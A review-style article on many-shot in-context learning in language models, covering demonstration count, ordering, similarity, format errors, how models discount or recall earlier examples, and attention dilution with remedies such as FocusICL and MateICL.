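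Shorter thinking could also come from imitating short examples. In *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models five worked solutions, and the models' thinking shrank toward the length of the examples. On AIME 2024, a hard mathematics contest, a 32-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 rechecked itself fewer than three times per problem instead of 414, and its accuracy rose from 10% to 43%. That gain is suspect because the scores without examples were low. The 7-billion-weight version scored 6.7% without examples, whereas Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, measured 42% for the same model on the following year's contest.

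Chung and colleagues tested more directly whether the models used the reasoning in the demonstrations. They kept every geometry question and final answer but replaced all the solutions with a copy of the first one. With 16 demonstrations, this barely changed accuracy. With 128, accuracy was 1.3 points lower for Qwen3-8B and 2.5 points lower for Qwen3-14B than with the original solutions. The researchers take this as evidence that the models learn procedures from the prompt.

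Much of the improvement didn't depend on those procedures. Between 16 and 128 demonstrations, Qwen3-8B gained 9.4 points with the proper solutions and 8.1 with the mismatched ones. Qwen3-14B gained 6.9 and 3.6 points respectively. Most of the smaller model's gain, and about half of the larger one's, must have come from something else, such as the questions, the final answers or the way the answers were written.

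### Similar questions with different solutions

Chung and colleagues tested whether similar demonstrations help with reasoning as they do with classification. They converted each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and built one prompt from the most similar training questions and another from the least similar. On average across five models, the similar questions gave better results on Banking-77, a classification task. They gave worse results on geometry, number theory and DetectiveQA than either the dissimilar questions or the original selection.

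The likely reason is that similar questions can need different procedures. In one of the study's examples, the query describes a right-angled triangle with a line drawn from the right angle to the longest side. It gives the lengths of the two short sides and asks for a length along the longest side. The retrieved question also asks for a length in a figure made of right-angled triangles, but those triangles all have a 60° angle, so its solution halves a side twice. The query needs Pythagoras' theorem and either an area calculation or a pair of similar triangles, so a model that copied the halving would get it wrong.

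Wang and colleagues saw this kind of copying in reasoning models. For each test question, they retrieved the most relevant examples from 114,000 solved problems with long solutions of the kind DeepSeek-R1 writes. Adding one example lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 by roughly 6 to 16%, and adding three lowered it by up to 35%. When an example shared phrases with the test question, the models sometimes treated the two as the same problem and reused the example's intermediate steps.

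The gains that Chung and colleagues found for reasoning models don't necessarily contradict this result, because the two studies tested different numbers of examples. Wang and colleagues compared one to three examples with none, while the tables in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* begin at 16. Accuracy could fall with the first few examples and recover as more varied ones are added. Without a score for a prompt with no examples, a rise between 16 and 128 solutions doesn't show that including solutions is better than including none.

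### The order of the solutions

In classification, the order of the demonstrations matters less as their number grows. Chung and colleagues compared five random orders of worked solutions at each prompt size and found that order mattered more as solutions were added. They propose that the model builds up a method as it reads, so an abrupt change of topic disrupts it, and a longer random sequence contains more abrupt changes.

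To measure abruptness, they embedded each complete demonstration as a point eᵢ and computed the angle by which the path through the points turns at each one:

θᵢ = arccos[(eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁)·(eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ) ÷ (‖eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁‖ ‖eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ‖)]

The angle is 0° if the path continues straight and 180° if it doubles back. When 128 demonstrations were ordered randomly, accuracy tended to be lower when the average angle was larger, with a correlation of −0.547 across three mathematics subjects.

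Their ordering method, Curvilinear Demonstration Selection, looks for a path with small turns. Checking every order is impossible, so the method assigns each pair of demonstrations a penalty, δ + γ, and searches for a route through all of them with a low total penalty, as in the traveling salesman problem. δ is the distance between the two demonstrations divided by the largest distance between any pair. γ is an estimated turning angle, scaled from 0 to 1. It is large when a third demonstration lies directly between the two, so the route tends not to skip intermediate steps. The program builds an initial route by always moving to the next demonstration with the lowest penalty, improves it by exchanging links, and cuts the finished loop at its longest link. Ordering 128 demonstrations takes less than a minute on an ordinary processor.

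The table compares this order with the original one for Qwen3-14B and OpenAI's gpt-5.2. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Task and model | Order | 16 solutions | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry, gpt-5.2 | original | 75.99 | 74.74 | 75.37 | 75.78 |
| Geometry, gpt-5.2 | smooth | 81.21 | 78.08 | 80.79 | 75.99 |
| Geometry, Qwen3-14B | original | 66.18 | 65.76 | 65.14 | 73.07 |
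| Geometry, Qwen3-14B | smooth | 65.55 | 68.27 | 68.89 | 73.90 |
| DetectiveQA, gpt-5.2 | original | 80.52 | 82.47 | 83.77 | 85.71 |
| DetectiveQA, gpt-5.2 | smooth | 80.52 | 83.12 | 85.06 | 88.31 |
| DetectiveQA, Qwen3-14B | original | 75.97 | 74.03 | 70.78 | 72.73 |
| DetectiveQA, Qwen3-14B | smooth | 76.62 | 75.32 | 73.38 | 75.32 |

The largest gain, 5.42 points, is for gpt-5.2 on geometry with 64 solutions, and it almost disappears with 128. With well-ordered solutions, gpt-5.2 did best on geometry at 16 and had lost five points by 128, so some reasoning models also get worse as solutions are added. Qwen3-14B lost about three points on DetectiveQA with solutions in the original order, but judging by the percentages, the test had only 154 questions, so the loss amounts to five questions.

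The original order is a weak baseline, because another order might beat it by chance. A stricter test compared the smooth order with a deliberately abrupt one that still kept related demonstrations close together. The smooth order did better in all 16 comparisons, which covered two models, two mathematics subjects and four prompt sizes. The order of worked solutions therefore matters, and smoothness seems to be part of the reason.

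Whether order matters more in longer prompts is less clear. In the stricter test, the average advantage of the smooth order shrank from 4.1 points with 16 solutions to 1.8 with 128. In the repeat with new demonstrations, the spread between random orders roughly doubled for Qwen2.5-14B on geometry but didn't grow for Qwen3-14B on number theory. The proposed explanation is also incomplete. A longer random sequence contains more sharp turns, but its average angle varies less from one random order to the next, which should make accuracy more stable.

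### Declines in GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3

Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025), in *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, found that GPT-4.1, a stronger model without extended reasoning, did worse with 400 worked examples than with eight on GSM8K and MATH500 (a 500-problem selection from MATH). It also did worse with 250 examples than with eight on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They ran these tests to find tasks on which many demonstrations helped, before studying their main subject, which was replacing demonstrations with a written summary.

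The outputs contained more format errors with the long prompts, which the researchers think caused part of the decline. They also suggest that GPT-4.1 had already learned the material, so the examples could add little. The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because the examples were competition problems from MATH500 rather than grade-school problems.

Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy fell clearly only on MATH500, from 86.3% with eight examples to 82.3% with 400. It rose from 94.5% to 95.1% on GSM8K and fell slightly on GPQA, from 57.1% to 56.7%. Each figure is an average of three runs, but the MATH500 test had only 100 problems, so even the four-point drop is uncertain.

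GPT-4.1 did gain from long prompts on eight tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles such as sorting words and naming the shape that a piece of code draws. Its average accuracy rose from 87.1% with eight examples to 91.0% with 100 or 150. Honda and colleagues chose these tasks because accuracy on them had improved, so the average is weak evidence about reasoning tasks in general. The contrast does fit their explanation, since a model can learn the rules of an unusual puzzle from examples.

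Upasani and colleagues found that accuracy peaked with fewer examples. Llama 3.3 70B did best on GPQA Diamond, the benchmark's hardest 198 questions, with four worked solutions, and its accuracy then levelled off and declined. In a separate run on a multiple-choice version of GPQA, it scored 48.0% with no examples, 51.9% with four, 50.0% with 16 and 48.8% with 32. On GSM8K, its accuracy rose from 87.6% to 94.7% with four examples and stayed there.

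Thirty-two worked solutions took up at most 14,700 tokens, about 11% of the model's context window, so the GPQA decline didn't come from a nearly full window. Upasani and colleagues suggest that the solutions competed for attention, an idea examined in later experiments on attention. But the decline may be due to chance, which on a 198-question test can move a score near 50% by about 3.5 points, roughly the height of the peak.

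Another problem is that the demonstrations use questions from GPQA Diamond itself. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept the 133 that reached the right answer. If they tested on all 198 questions, some prompts could have contained the answer to the query, but testing only on the remaining 65 would make the scores much less precise.

### Prior knowledge, unfamiliar style and format errors

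Examples help little when a model can already do the task. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found evidence of this on GSM8K and MATH with up to eight worked solutions. Recent models such as Qwen2.5 were generally at least as accurate without the solutions, while older or weaker ones such as Llama-2-7B still benefited from them. Replacing half the tokens in the solutions with "XXX" made little difference in most tests, so the stronger models were evidently not relying on their content. Prior knowledge can explain why accuracy stays flat as examples are added, but not why it would fall, because a model that did not use the examples would not get worse.

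Accuracy could decline because the model tries to imitate solutions in an unfamiliar style that it can't follow. Chung and colleagues tested this by replacing the dataset's solutions with ones the model had written. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on number theory was 3 to 4.5 points higher with its own solutions at every prompt size. For Llama 3.1 8B on geometry, they used only solutions that had ended in a wrong answer. With 16 of these, the model scored 35.6%, compared with 23.6% with the dataset's correct solutions.

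A solution's correctness therefore mattered less than how it was written. Llama didn't need solutions it had written itself, and it reached 33.5% accuracy with solutions from the larger Qwen2.5-14B. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt (2026)* also found that altering examples can lower accuracy even when they remain correct, including on math word problems and especially for smaller models.

However, style doesn't explain GPT-4.1's decline, because that model had written the solutions in its own prompts. It also doesn't explain the losses that Wang and colleagues found, because some of their models had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, the same kind that appeared in the prompts.

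Format errors are the easiest explanation to isolate, because researchers can rescore the same responses with a better answer extractor. Cheng and colleagues did this after noticing that a standard scoring program took the last number in a response as the answer, even when the model had put its answer in a marked box earlier. Worked solutions had appeared to improve accuracy on GSM8K, but after the correction the advantage disappeared for most of the stronger models.

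Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, found an even larger effect with Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model. It scored 67.7% on 200 MATH500 problems without demonstrations and 77.9% with three worked solutions. When a second model extracted the answers from responses marked wrong, the score without demonstrations rose to 91.1%. The ten-point gain with worked solutions could have come entirely from the model learning how to present its answer.

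The geometry results of Chung and colleagues need the same check. A score of about 76% is surprisingly low for gpt-5.2 on high-school problems, and exact matching may have rejected correct answers written in another form. Honda and colleagues didn't rescore GPT-4.1's answers with a second extractor, so it is unknown how much of its decline is due to format. One experiment could separate all three explanations if it varied who wrote the solutions, rescored every answer, and tested prompts with anywhere from zero to several hundred examples.

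Longer prompts can also lower accuracy when the quality of the examples stays constant. Zhang and colleagues reworded each of 318 MATH500 problems, kept the underlying solution the same, and used the reworded version as the demonstration for the original. One copy of the demonstration raised accuracy well above the baseline with no examples. Repeating it helped at first, but accuracy eventually fell below that baseline. The repeated text contained nothing unfamiliar or irrelevant, so the extra length must have caused the fall.

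In another test by the same researchers, Ministral 3 8B scored 87.5% on MATH500 with no examples, 68.1% with three random worked solutions and 26.5% with three much longer solutions to similar problems. With the longer solutions, 64.3% of its responses gave the answer to one of the demonstrations instead of the query. Using only one of the long solutions brought accuracy back to 68.5%. Forgetting can't explain these errors, because the demonstrations still strongly influenced the answers.

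## Tests of whether models forget earlier examples

In ordinary tasks, it is hard to tell whether an early example has lost its influence, because nobody knows how much influence it should have. Researchers therefore use artificial sequences, for which they can calculate the right weight of every item. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2025) used rolls of a biased die and random numbers from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve).

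They compared each model's predictions with those of a Bayesian filter, a procedure that assigns a probability to every possible value of an unknown quantity and revises these probabilities after each observation. An ordinary filter never reduces the weight of old evidence. The discounted version weakens it before adding anything new:

pₜ(θ) ∝ [pₜ₋₁(θ)]^γ × P(xₜ | θ)

Here θ is the unknown quantity, such as the bias of the die, and pₜ(θ) is the probability of θ after t observations. P(xₜ | θ) is the probability of the newest observation if θ is the true value, and ∝ means that the results are scaled to add up to one. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 1, the filter gives earlier observations their full weight, and near 0 it uses little more than the latest observation.

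Each step multiplies the weight of all older evidence by γ, so an observation k steps old has a weight of γᵏ. If γ is 0.95, the weight halves about every 13.5 steps. The weights of an endless series of observations add up to 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so all the examples the filter has seen count for no more than 20 examples at full weight.

Both tasks had 100 observations, with a change at the 51st. In the die task, a different face became the most common. In the Gaussian task, the mean moved from 2 to −2, with the spread unchanged. The researchers recorded the model's probabilities for the next outcome at every step, then fitted γ to bring the filter's predictions as close as possible to the model's over the whole sequence. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B. The best γ was below 1 for every model, and the instruction-tuned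 models discounted earlier observations more strongly. The remaining gap between model and filter was typically less than 13% of the total error, so the filter described the models' behavior well.

However, discounting older examples is the right response to these tasks. Leaving aside its starting belief, a filter with perfect memory would end the Gaussian task with an estimate near 0, the average of the two halves, although the true mean by then is −2. With γ at 0.95, it would end at about −1.7. A fitted γ below 1 on a changing task is therefore not evidence of a defect on a fixed task, such as sorting bank messages into categories that never change.

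The result may not show steady discounting of older data. When the researchers divided one model's internal states into two groups by similarity, the groups matched the periods before and after the change almost perfectly. A model that detected the change and then ignored the data from before it would produce the same two groups, and a γ below 1 would fit its predictions too.

### Fixed and changing coins

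Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested both fixed coins and a changing one, and they attribute most of the models' errors to poor starting beliefs. Before seeing any flips, every model favored heads. Stating the coin's bias in words had little effect on models without instruction training, which still gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80%. Showing them flips worked better. Three flips in the prompt significantly improved Llama-3.1-8B's predictions, and more flips improved them further, but even after 100 they didn't fully match the coin's bias.

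The researchers conclude that the models update their estimates in a broadly sound way. But the effect of a poor starting belief should have mostly faded after 100 flips. Suppose a model starts with a belief equivalent to having seen ten flips, seven of them heads, and the coin lands on heads 20% of the time. With perfect memory, its estimate after 100 flips would be about (7 + 20)/110, or 25%. A larger error would require a much stronger starting belief or some loss of evidence.

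The same study found evidence of such a loss. Gupta and colleagues also gave the models 50 flips of a coin that favored heads three to one, followed by 50 flips of a coin that favored tails by the same margin. For coins, the discounted filter keeps running counts of heads and tails, and multiplies both by γ before adding each new flip. It estimates the chance of heads as the heads count divided by the total. A filter with perfect memory didn't match the models, but a discounted one sometimes matched them almost exactly. The last two columns below are calculated from the fitted γ.

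| Model | Best-fitting γ | Flips until a flip's weight halves | Total weight of an endless run, in flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.9107 | 7.4 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8807 | 5.5 | 8.4 |
| Phi-2 | 0.8781 | 5.3 | 8.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6903 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.4910 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.4655 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.3268 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.3087 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

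These discounts are severe. If Llama-3.1-8B applied the same discount to a fixed coin with a 20% chance of heads, its estimate would depend so heavily on the last few flips that it would typically be off by ten percentage points. With perfect memory and 100 flips, the typical error would be four points. Discounting could therefore account for part of the shortfall that the researchers attribute to starting beliefs. They fitted γ only on the changing coin, and fitting it on a fixed one would help to settle this.

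The fitted values can't be a general property of the models, though. In tests by Upasani and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept improving on Banking-77 with hundreds of demonstrations or more. With a γ of 0.47, practically all the weight would fall on the last ten demonstrations, so adding hundreds more wouldn't help. The model must treat labelled messages differently from coin flips, perhaps because a new message resembles some earlier messages more than others, whereas all flips look alike.

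The two studies differ on the role of attention. Gupta and colleagues found almost no correlation between the total attention weight on a group of flips and the quality of the model's estimate. Zhang, Yang and Wang found a strong correlation for Llama-3.1-8B on the die task. The more attention went to past rolls, the smaller the gap between the model and its best-fitting filter (a correlation of −0.85). Both attention and the gap could change as the sequence gets longer, so the correlation is weak evidence that attention causes better updating.

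### Asking for the first value or the latest

In tests where models must recall a specific item, they recall early items better than later ones, the opposite of what would happen if they gradually discounted everything they read. This research uses two terms from the psychology of memory: proactive interference, in which older material disrupts the recall of newer material, and retroactive interference, in which newer material disrupts the recall of older material.

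*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tested proactive interference with a stream of updates to 46 keys. The key "visual art", for example, might have the value Braque, then Pollock, then Basquiat, with updates to other keys in between. At the end, the model had to give the latest value of every key. As the number of updates per key rose from 3 to 400, accuracy fell by about the same number of points with each doubling. The largest models did fairly well at 400 updates, but all but one of the medium-sized models had dropped to zero.

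Most wrong answers were older values of the right key. With few updates, they came from just before the correct value, and with more updates they came from further back. Instructions to forget the earlier values raised accuracy by less than ten points at 100 updates. A mock exchange inserted 120 updates before the end helped more. In it, a user asked for the current values and an assistant answered. With the exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it had at 30 to 45 without it, presumably because the exchange marked the earlier updates as part of a finished task.

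More updates also make the prompt longer, so Wang and Sun ran a control at constant length. They kept all 46 keys in the stream, with 125 or 350 updates each, and varied only how many keys the model had to track and report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect with two keys but scored under 5% with 46. Neither prompt length nor the number of outdated values can explain this difference, since both were constant. With only two keys to report, the model could find each one's latest value among more than a hundred older ones, so the information was still accessible. The failure came from having to track or report many values at once.

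Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, compared the two directions of interference by giving 39 models the same streams and asking for either the first or the latest value in each of 46 categories. With three values per category, average accuracy was about 94% for both questions. Accuracy on first values was still 96.0% with 50 values per category, then fell to 72.9% at 100, 45.5% at 200 and 24.6% at 300. Accuracy on the latest values was 3% at 300. Every model did better on first values over the whole range.

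When models got the latest value wrong, they most often gave another value from the same category (56.1% of errors), but when they got the first value wrong, they most often gave no value at all (50.8%). Fewer than 1% of the errors in either case were values from outside the stream, whereas Wang and Sun found that such errors became common when there were many updates.

Chattaraj and Raj suggest that transformers inherently favor early material because every later token can attend to it. The test also favored the first values, which all appeared in the opening 46 pairs, while the latest values were scattered among outdated ones near the end. With random shuffling, the latest value farthest from the end would be about 200 pairs away from it on average. Identifying a latest value is also harder than finding the first mention of a category, because the model must determine that no newer value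 follows.

Some of the figures for individual models look unreliable. GPT-5 has the same overall score on first values as OpenAI's o1, but its listed accuracy at 300 values is 38%, compared with 100% for o1. Truncation may explain some of the failures, because the longest streams contained 13,800 pairs and one of the 39 models, GPT-3.5-turbo, has a window of only about 16,000 tokens, which can't hold them. The averages are a better guide, but Claude Opus 4.5 is an important exception to them, scoring 178.4 on first values and 170.3 on latest values out of a maximum of about 188. If those scores are right, a strong preference for early values isn't inevitable in a transformer.

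Neither study provides much evidence about ordinary demonstrations, where old examples don't become outdated. If a model classifies a message about a stolen card by relying on the second demonstration in the prompt instead of the latest, it still gives the right category. Relying on an earlier example causes an error only when the correct answer has since changed.

### Returning to an earlier task

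*In-Context Learning can Perform Continual Learning Like Humans* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a setting in which an earlier task stays valid while the model works on others.

Each task was a Markov chain, a random sequence in which the next state depends only on the current one. The chains had four or eight states and randomly chosen transition probabilities, so the models couldn't have learned them in training. A label in the prompt marked which parts came from the target chain and which from others.

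The researchers compared three schedules: one block of 100 steps from the target chain, one block of 500, and five blocks of 100 separated by 200 steps from other chains. They then followed each schedule with up to 700 steps from a different chain and tested the model on the target chain again. A score of 1 means the predictions match the target chain's true probabilities, and 0 means the model has kept nothing it had learned.

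With the spaced schedule, Llama3-8B scored 0.78 on the eight-state chains when the final interruption began and 0.79 after 600 steps of interruption. The score of a small neural network trained on the same sequence by ordinary gradient descent fell from 0.58 to 0.45, a case of catastrophic forgetting. With any of the discount factors fitted to the coin flips, Llama3-8B would have forgotten the target chain long before step 600.

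After a single block of either length, however, the language models' scores dropped sharply as soon as the other chain began, then declined only slightly. Gradual forgetting would produce a small drop that grew over time. The sudden drop looks more like interference, in which the model keeps predicting from the previous chain. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* derives this kind of interference from the mathematics of attention.

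Kang and colleagues compare the advantage of spacing to human memory, which lasts longer after spaced practice than after practice in one session. A simpler explanation is that the spaced prompt returns to the target chain several times, so it shows the model that the label marks a switch back. Removing the labels lowered scores under every schedule, most of all under the spaced one, which is consistent with this explanation. Labelling each demonstration with its task is an easy precaution when a prompt contains several tasks.

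### Position in the prompt

Early work suggested that models lose track of information even in short prompts. *In-context Interference in Chat-based Large Language Models* (Coleman, Hurtado and Lomonaco, 2023) tested Vicuna-13B on a series of two-sentence stories about where people had gone. The model answered every question correctly when the prompt contained one story, but only about 75% when it contained eight.

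*Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023), the best-known result of that period, varied the position of the information a model needed. Models recalled it less well from the middle of a long prompt than from either end. This pattern differs from discounting, which would make recall worst at the beginning, and from a simple preference for early material, which would make it worst at the end.

Frontier models have since become much better at finding things in long prompts. In one demanding test, a model must reproduce one of several similar items hidden in a long conversation, such as the second poem about tapirs. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* lists a score of 58.6% for an older model, MiniMax M1 40K, with two such items in up to a million tokens. The programmer Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, scored 100% with eight items in 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% in 512,000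 to a million.

A model with these scores can't be much worse at finding items in the middle of the prompt than elsewhere, at least for this kind of search. The scores are weaker evidence about interference, because each item has only seven competing items, compared with 299 in Chattaraj and Raj's hardest streams.

Scores are lower when a model has to combine many parts of a prompt, and they still fall as the prompt gets longer. The GraphWalks test fills the prompt with a list of links between points in a network. Agentpedia reports that Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, scored 97.5 out of 100 at a million tokens when asked which points link directly to a given one. When the model had to follow links step by step, its score fell from 91.1 at 256,000 tokens to 79.4 at a million.

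Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* lists a best pass rate of only 43.9%, from Claude Fable 5.2, on a test of reasoning over long, fragmented medical records. The cases might be difficult even with short records, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of length.

### Retrieving a fact and learning from an example

The answer to a retrieval question is written in one place in the prompt, and the model succeeds by finding it and ignoring the rest. When a model learns from demonstrations, the answer to the new query may not appear in the prompt at all. To classify a message about a cash machine that swallowed a card, the model might need to combine several demonstrations about lost cards with several about faulty machines. The other demonstrations then provide more evidence about the task instead of distracting the model.

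A model that is good at retrieving demonstrations from its prompt may not be good at learning from them, and vice versa. For example, it could reproduce the 4,000th demonstration word for word when asked but not use it when classifying a new message. It could also use a demonstration without being able to say where in the prompt it was. Classification tasks such as Banking-77 fall between retrieval and learning, because a model can often answer correctly by finding a similar message and copying its category.

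Deleting a category's only example from prompts of increasing length would directly test whether the example's influence fades as the prompt grows. Repeating the test with the example at the start, middle and end would separate the effect of its position from that of prompt length. In the closest result so far, from Li and colleagues' sorted prompts, two small models showed signs of forgetting but GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro did not.

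## Experiments on how attention is divided among demonstrations

Every demonstration added to a prompt takes some attention weight from everything else, including the query. In *Focused Large Language Models are Stable Many-Shot Learners*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue that accuracy sometimes falls as demonstrations are added because the model gives too little attention to the query.

### The query's share of attention

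When the model writes its answer, each head reads two groups of tokens, the demonstrations and the query. Let E_D be the sum of exp(score) over the demonstration tokens, and E_Q the same sum over the query tokens. The demonstrations' share of the attention is

λ = E_D ÷ (E_D + E_Q)

and the head's output is

(1 − λ) × (output from the query tokens) + λ × (output from the demonstration tokens)

This follows from the attention formula. The full output is the sum of exp(score) × value over all tokens, divided by E_D + E_Q. Dividing the demonstrations' part of that sum by E_D instead gives what the head would output if it read only the demonstrations, and multiplying by λ restores the original divisor. The query's part works the same way, with 1 − λ in place of λ. Each new demonstration adds a positive amount to E_D, so λ rises as long as the scores stay the same. Some theories of in-context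 learning leave out softmax to simplify the mathematics, which removes this competition between the demonstrations and the query.

Suppose that every token has the same attention score, the query has 50 tokens, and each demonstration has 27, the average in Banking-77. The query's share of the attention then equals its share of the tokens.

| Demonstrations | Demonstration tokens | Query's share (1 − λ) | Rise in the query's scores needed to restore 15.6% |
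|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 270 | 15.6% | 0 |
| 100 | 2,700 | 1.8% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 27,000 | 0.2% | 4.6 |

With 100 times as many demonstrations, exp(score) for the query tokens must be 100 times as large to keep the same share of attention, so the score must rise by about 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) and *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) both give general versions of this result. To keep a fixed share of the attention, a relevant token must outscore the others by a margin that grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens. In *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, Hayase and Karakida (2026) show that how much a head must sharpen its attention depends on how many competing tokens score close to the highest one. Assuming equal scores is therefore pessimistic. If most demonstration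 tokens score far below the query's tokens, thousands of them may take little attention.

A low share of attention on the query isn't necessarily harmful, either. By the later layers, the last token's vector contains information about the query that earlier layers collected. A head that uses this information to find similar bank messages should put most of its weight on the demonstrations. The amount of attention also mattered little in the coin-flip study.

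### Blank spaces, distance and competing statements

Yuan and colleagues tested their explanation on LongChat-7B, an open model with a 32,000-token window. The model had to count how often the letter A appears among five candidates, a task they had invented. As they added demonstrations, the average attention to each query token fell, as the formula predicts. They then kept the number of demonstrations at 100 and added blank spaces to the end of each one. Adding more spaces reduced both attention to the query and accuracy, although the spaces contained no information.

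The spaces also moved the demonstrations further from the query and made the prompt look unlike ordinary text. They took attention away from the words in the demonstrations, so the model could have failed because it used the demonstrations less, not because it paid too little attention to the query.

Distance can matter even when the extra tokens receive no attention. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) placed filler between the information needed for a problem and the question about it. With up to 30,000 tokens in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite exactly 970 of 1,000 problems from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than with the short prompt. Accuracy also fell when the researchers masked the filler, blocking all attention to it. Dilution can't explain that loss,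 because the masked tokens couldn't take attention from the question.

Whitespace affected commercial models unevenly. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 1.0 point on MMLU and 7.0 on the GSM8K word problems, while Gemini gained 6.2 on GSM8K. Claude 3.5 fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on MMLU. Guessing would score about 25%, so many of its answers were probably missing or in the wrong format.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, questions whether masking is a fair test of the effect of length. Masked filler leaves a long gap in the position numbers, which a model never encounters in training. Liu hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in prompts of up to 32,000 tokens and asked for the code. With visible neutral filler (random numbers, random words or a repeated sentence), Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly at least 96% of the time at 32,000 tokens. When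 Liu masked the same filler, accuracy fell to around 50%.

In a smaller comparison on MMLU, the same model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% when neutral text brought the prompt to 4,096 tokens, and 36.0% when whitespace brought it to the same length. Blank spaces can therefore lower scores much more than ordinary text of the same length, so the blank-space test by Yuan and colleagues probably exaggerates the effect of extra demonstrations.

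Attention predicted failure in Liu's retrieval task. Across 126,473 trials with five models of up to three billion parameters, the attention on the hidden statement explained 35 to 58% of the variation in how much the filler hurt the answer, while prompt length explained 2 to 8%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the filler did almost no harm until the statement's share of attention had fallen to about 0.35, after which the harm rose steeply. Liu measured attention without changing it, so these figures don't prove that the lower share caused the failures.

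The most damaging filler was a statement that gave a different code for the same word. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 25 to 52% when the filler contained at least one such statement and 97 to 100% when it contained none, even if the filler used the same sentence pattern. Most demonstrations in a classification prompt resemble the harmless filler, because they share the query's format but concern something else. A demonstration equivalent to a conflicting statement would be a message almost identical to the query but labeled with a different category. Adding demonstrations makes both helpful and misleading near-matches more likely, and the balance between them may matter more than the total number of tokens.

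### Restoring the query's share

Yuan and colleagues designed a remedy called FocusICL, which changes how a model attends to the prompt but needs no training. In each attention layer, it masks the demonstration tokens with the lowest scores, up to 40% of them. It also divides the demonstrations into batches that can't attend to one another. The query attends to each batch separately, and the method averages the results, giving more weight to batches with higher total exp(score).

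Because each batch's total includes the query tokens, the averaging gives the same output as ordinary attention would if the query appeared once for every batch, ignoring changes in position. Splitting 1,000 demonstrations into 100 batches therefore counts the query 100 times, which has the same effect as adding 4.6 to its scores. In the worked example, that would return its share to 15.6%.

The researchers tested three models on five tasks: two sets of commonsense questions, a set of science questions, GSM8K and the letter-counting task. Memory limited them to between 80 and 448 demonstrations. The table gives average accuracy over the five tasks. The "best number" column gives the accuracy when they used separate validation questions to choose the number of demonstrations.

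| Model | All demonstrations | Best number | Masking only | FocusICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongChat-7B | 51.28% | 52.04% | 53.49% | 56.06% |
| Vicuna-7B | 59.23% | 59.87% | 60.42% | 62.37% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 81.10% | 82.48% | 81.56% | 83.11% |

FocusICL gained an average of 3.31 points over using all the demonstrations in the ordinary way. But when more demonstrations lower accuracy, a user can use fewer, and FocusICL beat that option by only 0.63 points on Llama-3-8B, the strongest of the three models. A few tasks also account for much of the average. Accuracy rose by 12.9 points on letter counting with LongChat and by 7.8 points on one set of commonsense questions with Vicuna.

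The masking results show more directly that some tokens lower accuracy. On letter counting, masking the 40% of tokens with the lowest attention raised LongChat's accuracy from 79.04% to 85.68%. Masking a random 40% lowered it to 35.00%, and masking the 40% with the highest attention left the model repeating the word "nobody".

The effect of batching is harder to interpret, because batching increases attention to the query and also stops most demonstrations from attending to one another. With 80 worked solutions from GSM8K, LongChat's accuracy was highest with batches of eight, at 12.28%. It was 11.00% with a single batch and 10.46% with batches of two, although the smallest batches gave the query the largest share of attention.

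*MateICL* (Ahmed, Wenbo and Liu, 2025) builds on an existing method that fits more examples into an older model by dividing them into several windows that reuse the same position numbers, and letting the query attend to all of them. *MateICL* multiplies the attention weight on the query by a factor that grows with the number of windows (5 for nine windows), without changing which demonstrations can attend to one another.

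LLaMA-7B averaged 79.7% over seven classification tasks with one window and 64.6% with nine. The extra weight on the query raised the nine-window average to 83.0%, a gain of more than 18 points, so a lack of attention to the query clearly did harm here. But nine sets of tokens shared the same positions, which the model had never seen in training and which doesn't happen in ordinary prompts. With newer models and longer windows, the extra weight raised the classification average only from 86.0% to 86.3% for Qwen2-7B and from 84.9% to 86.3% for Llama-3-8B.

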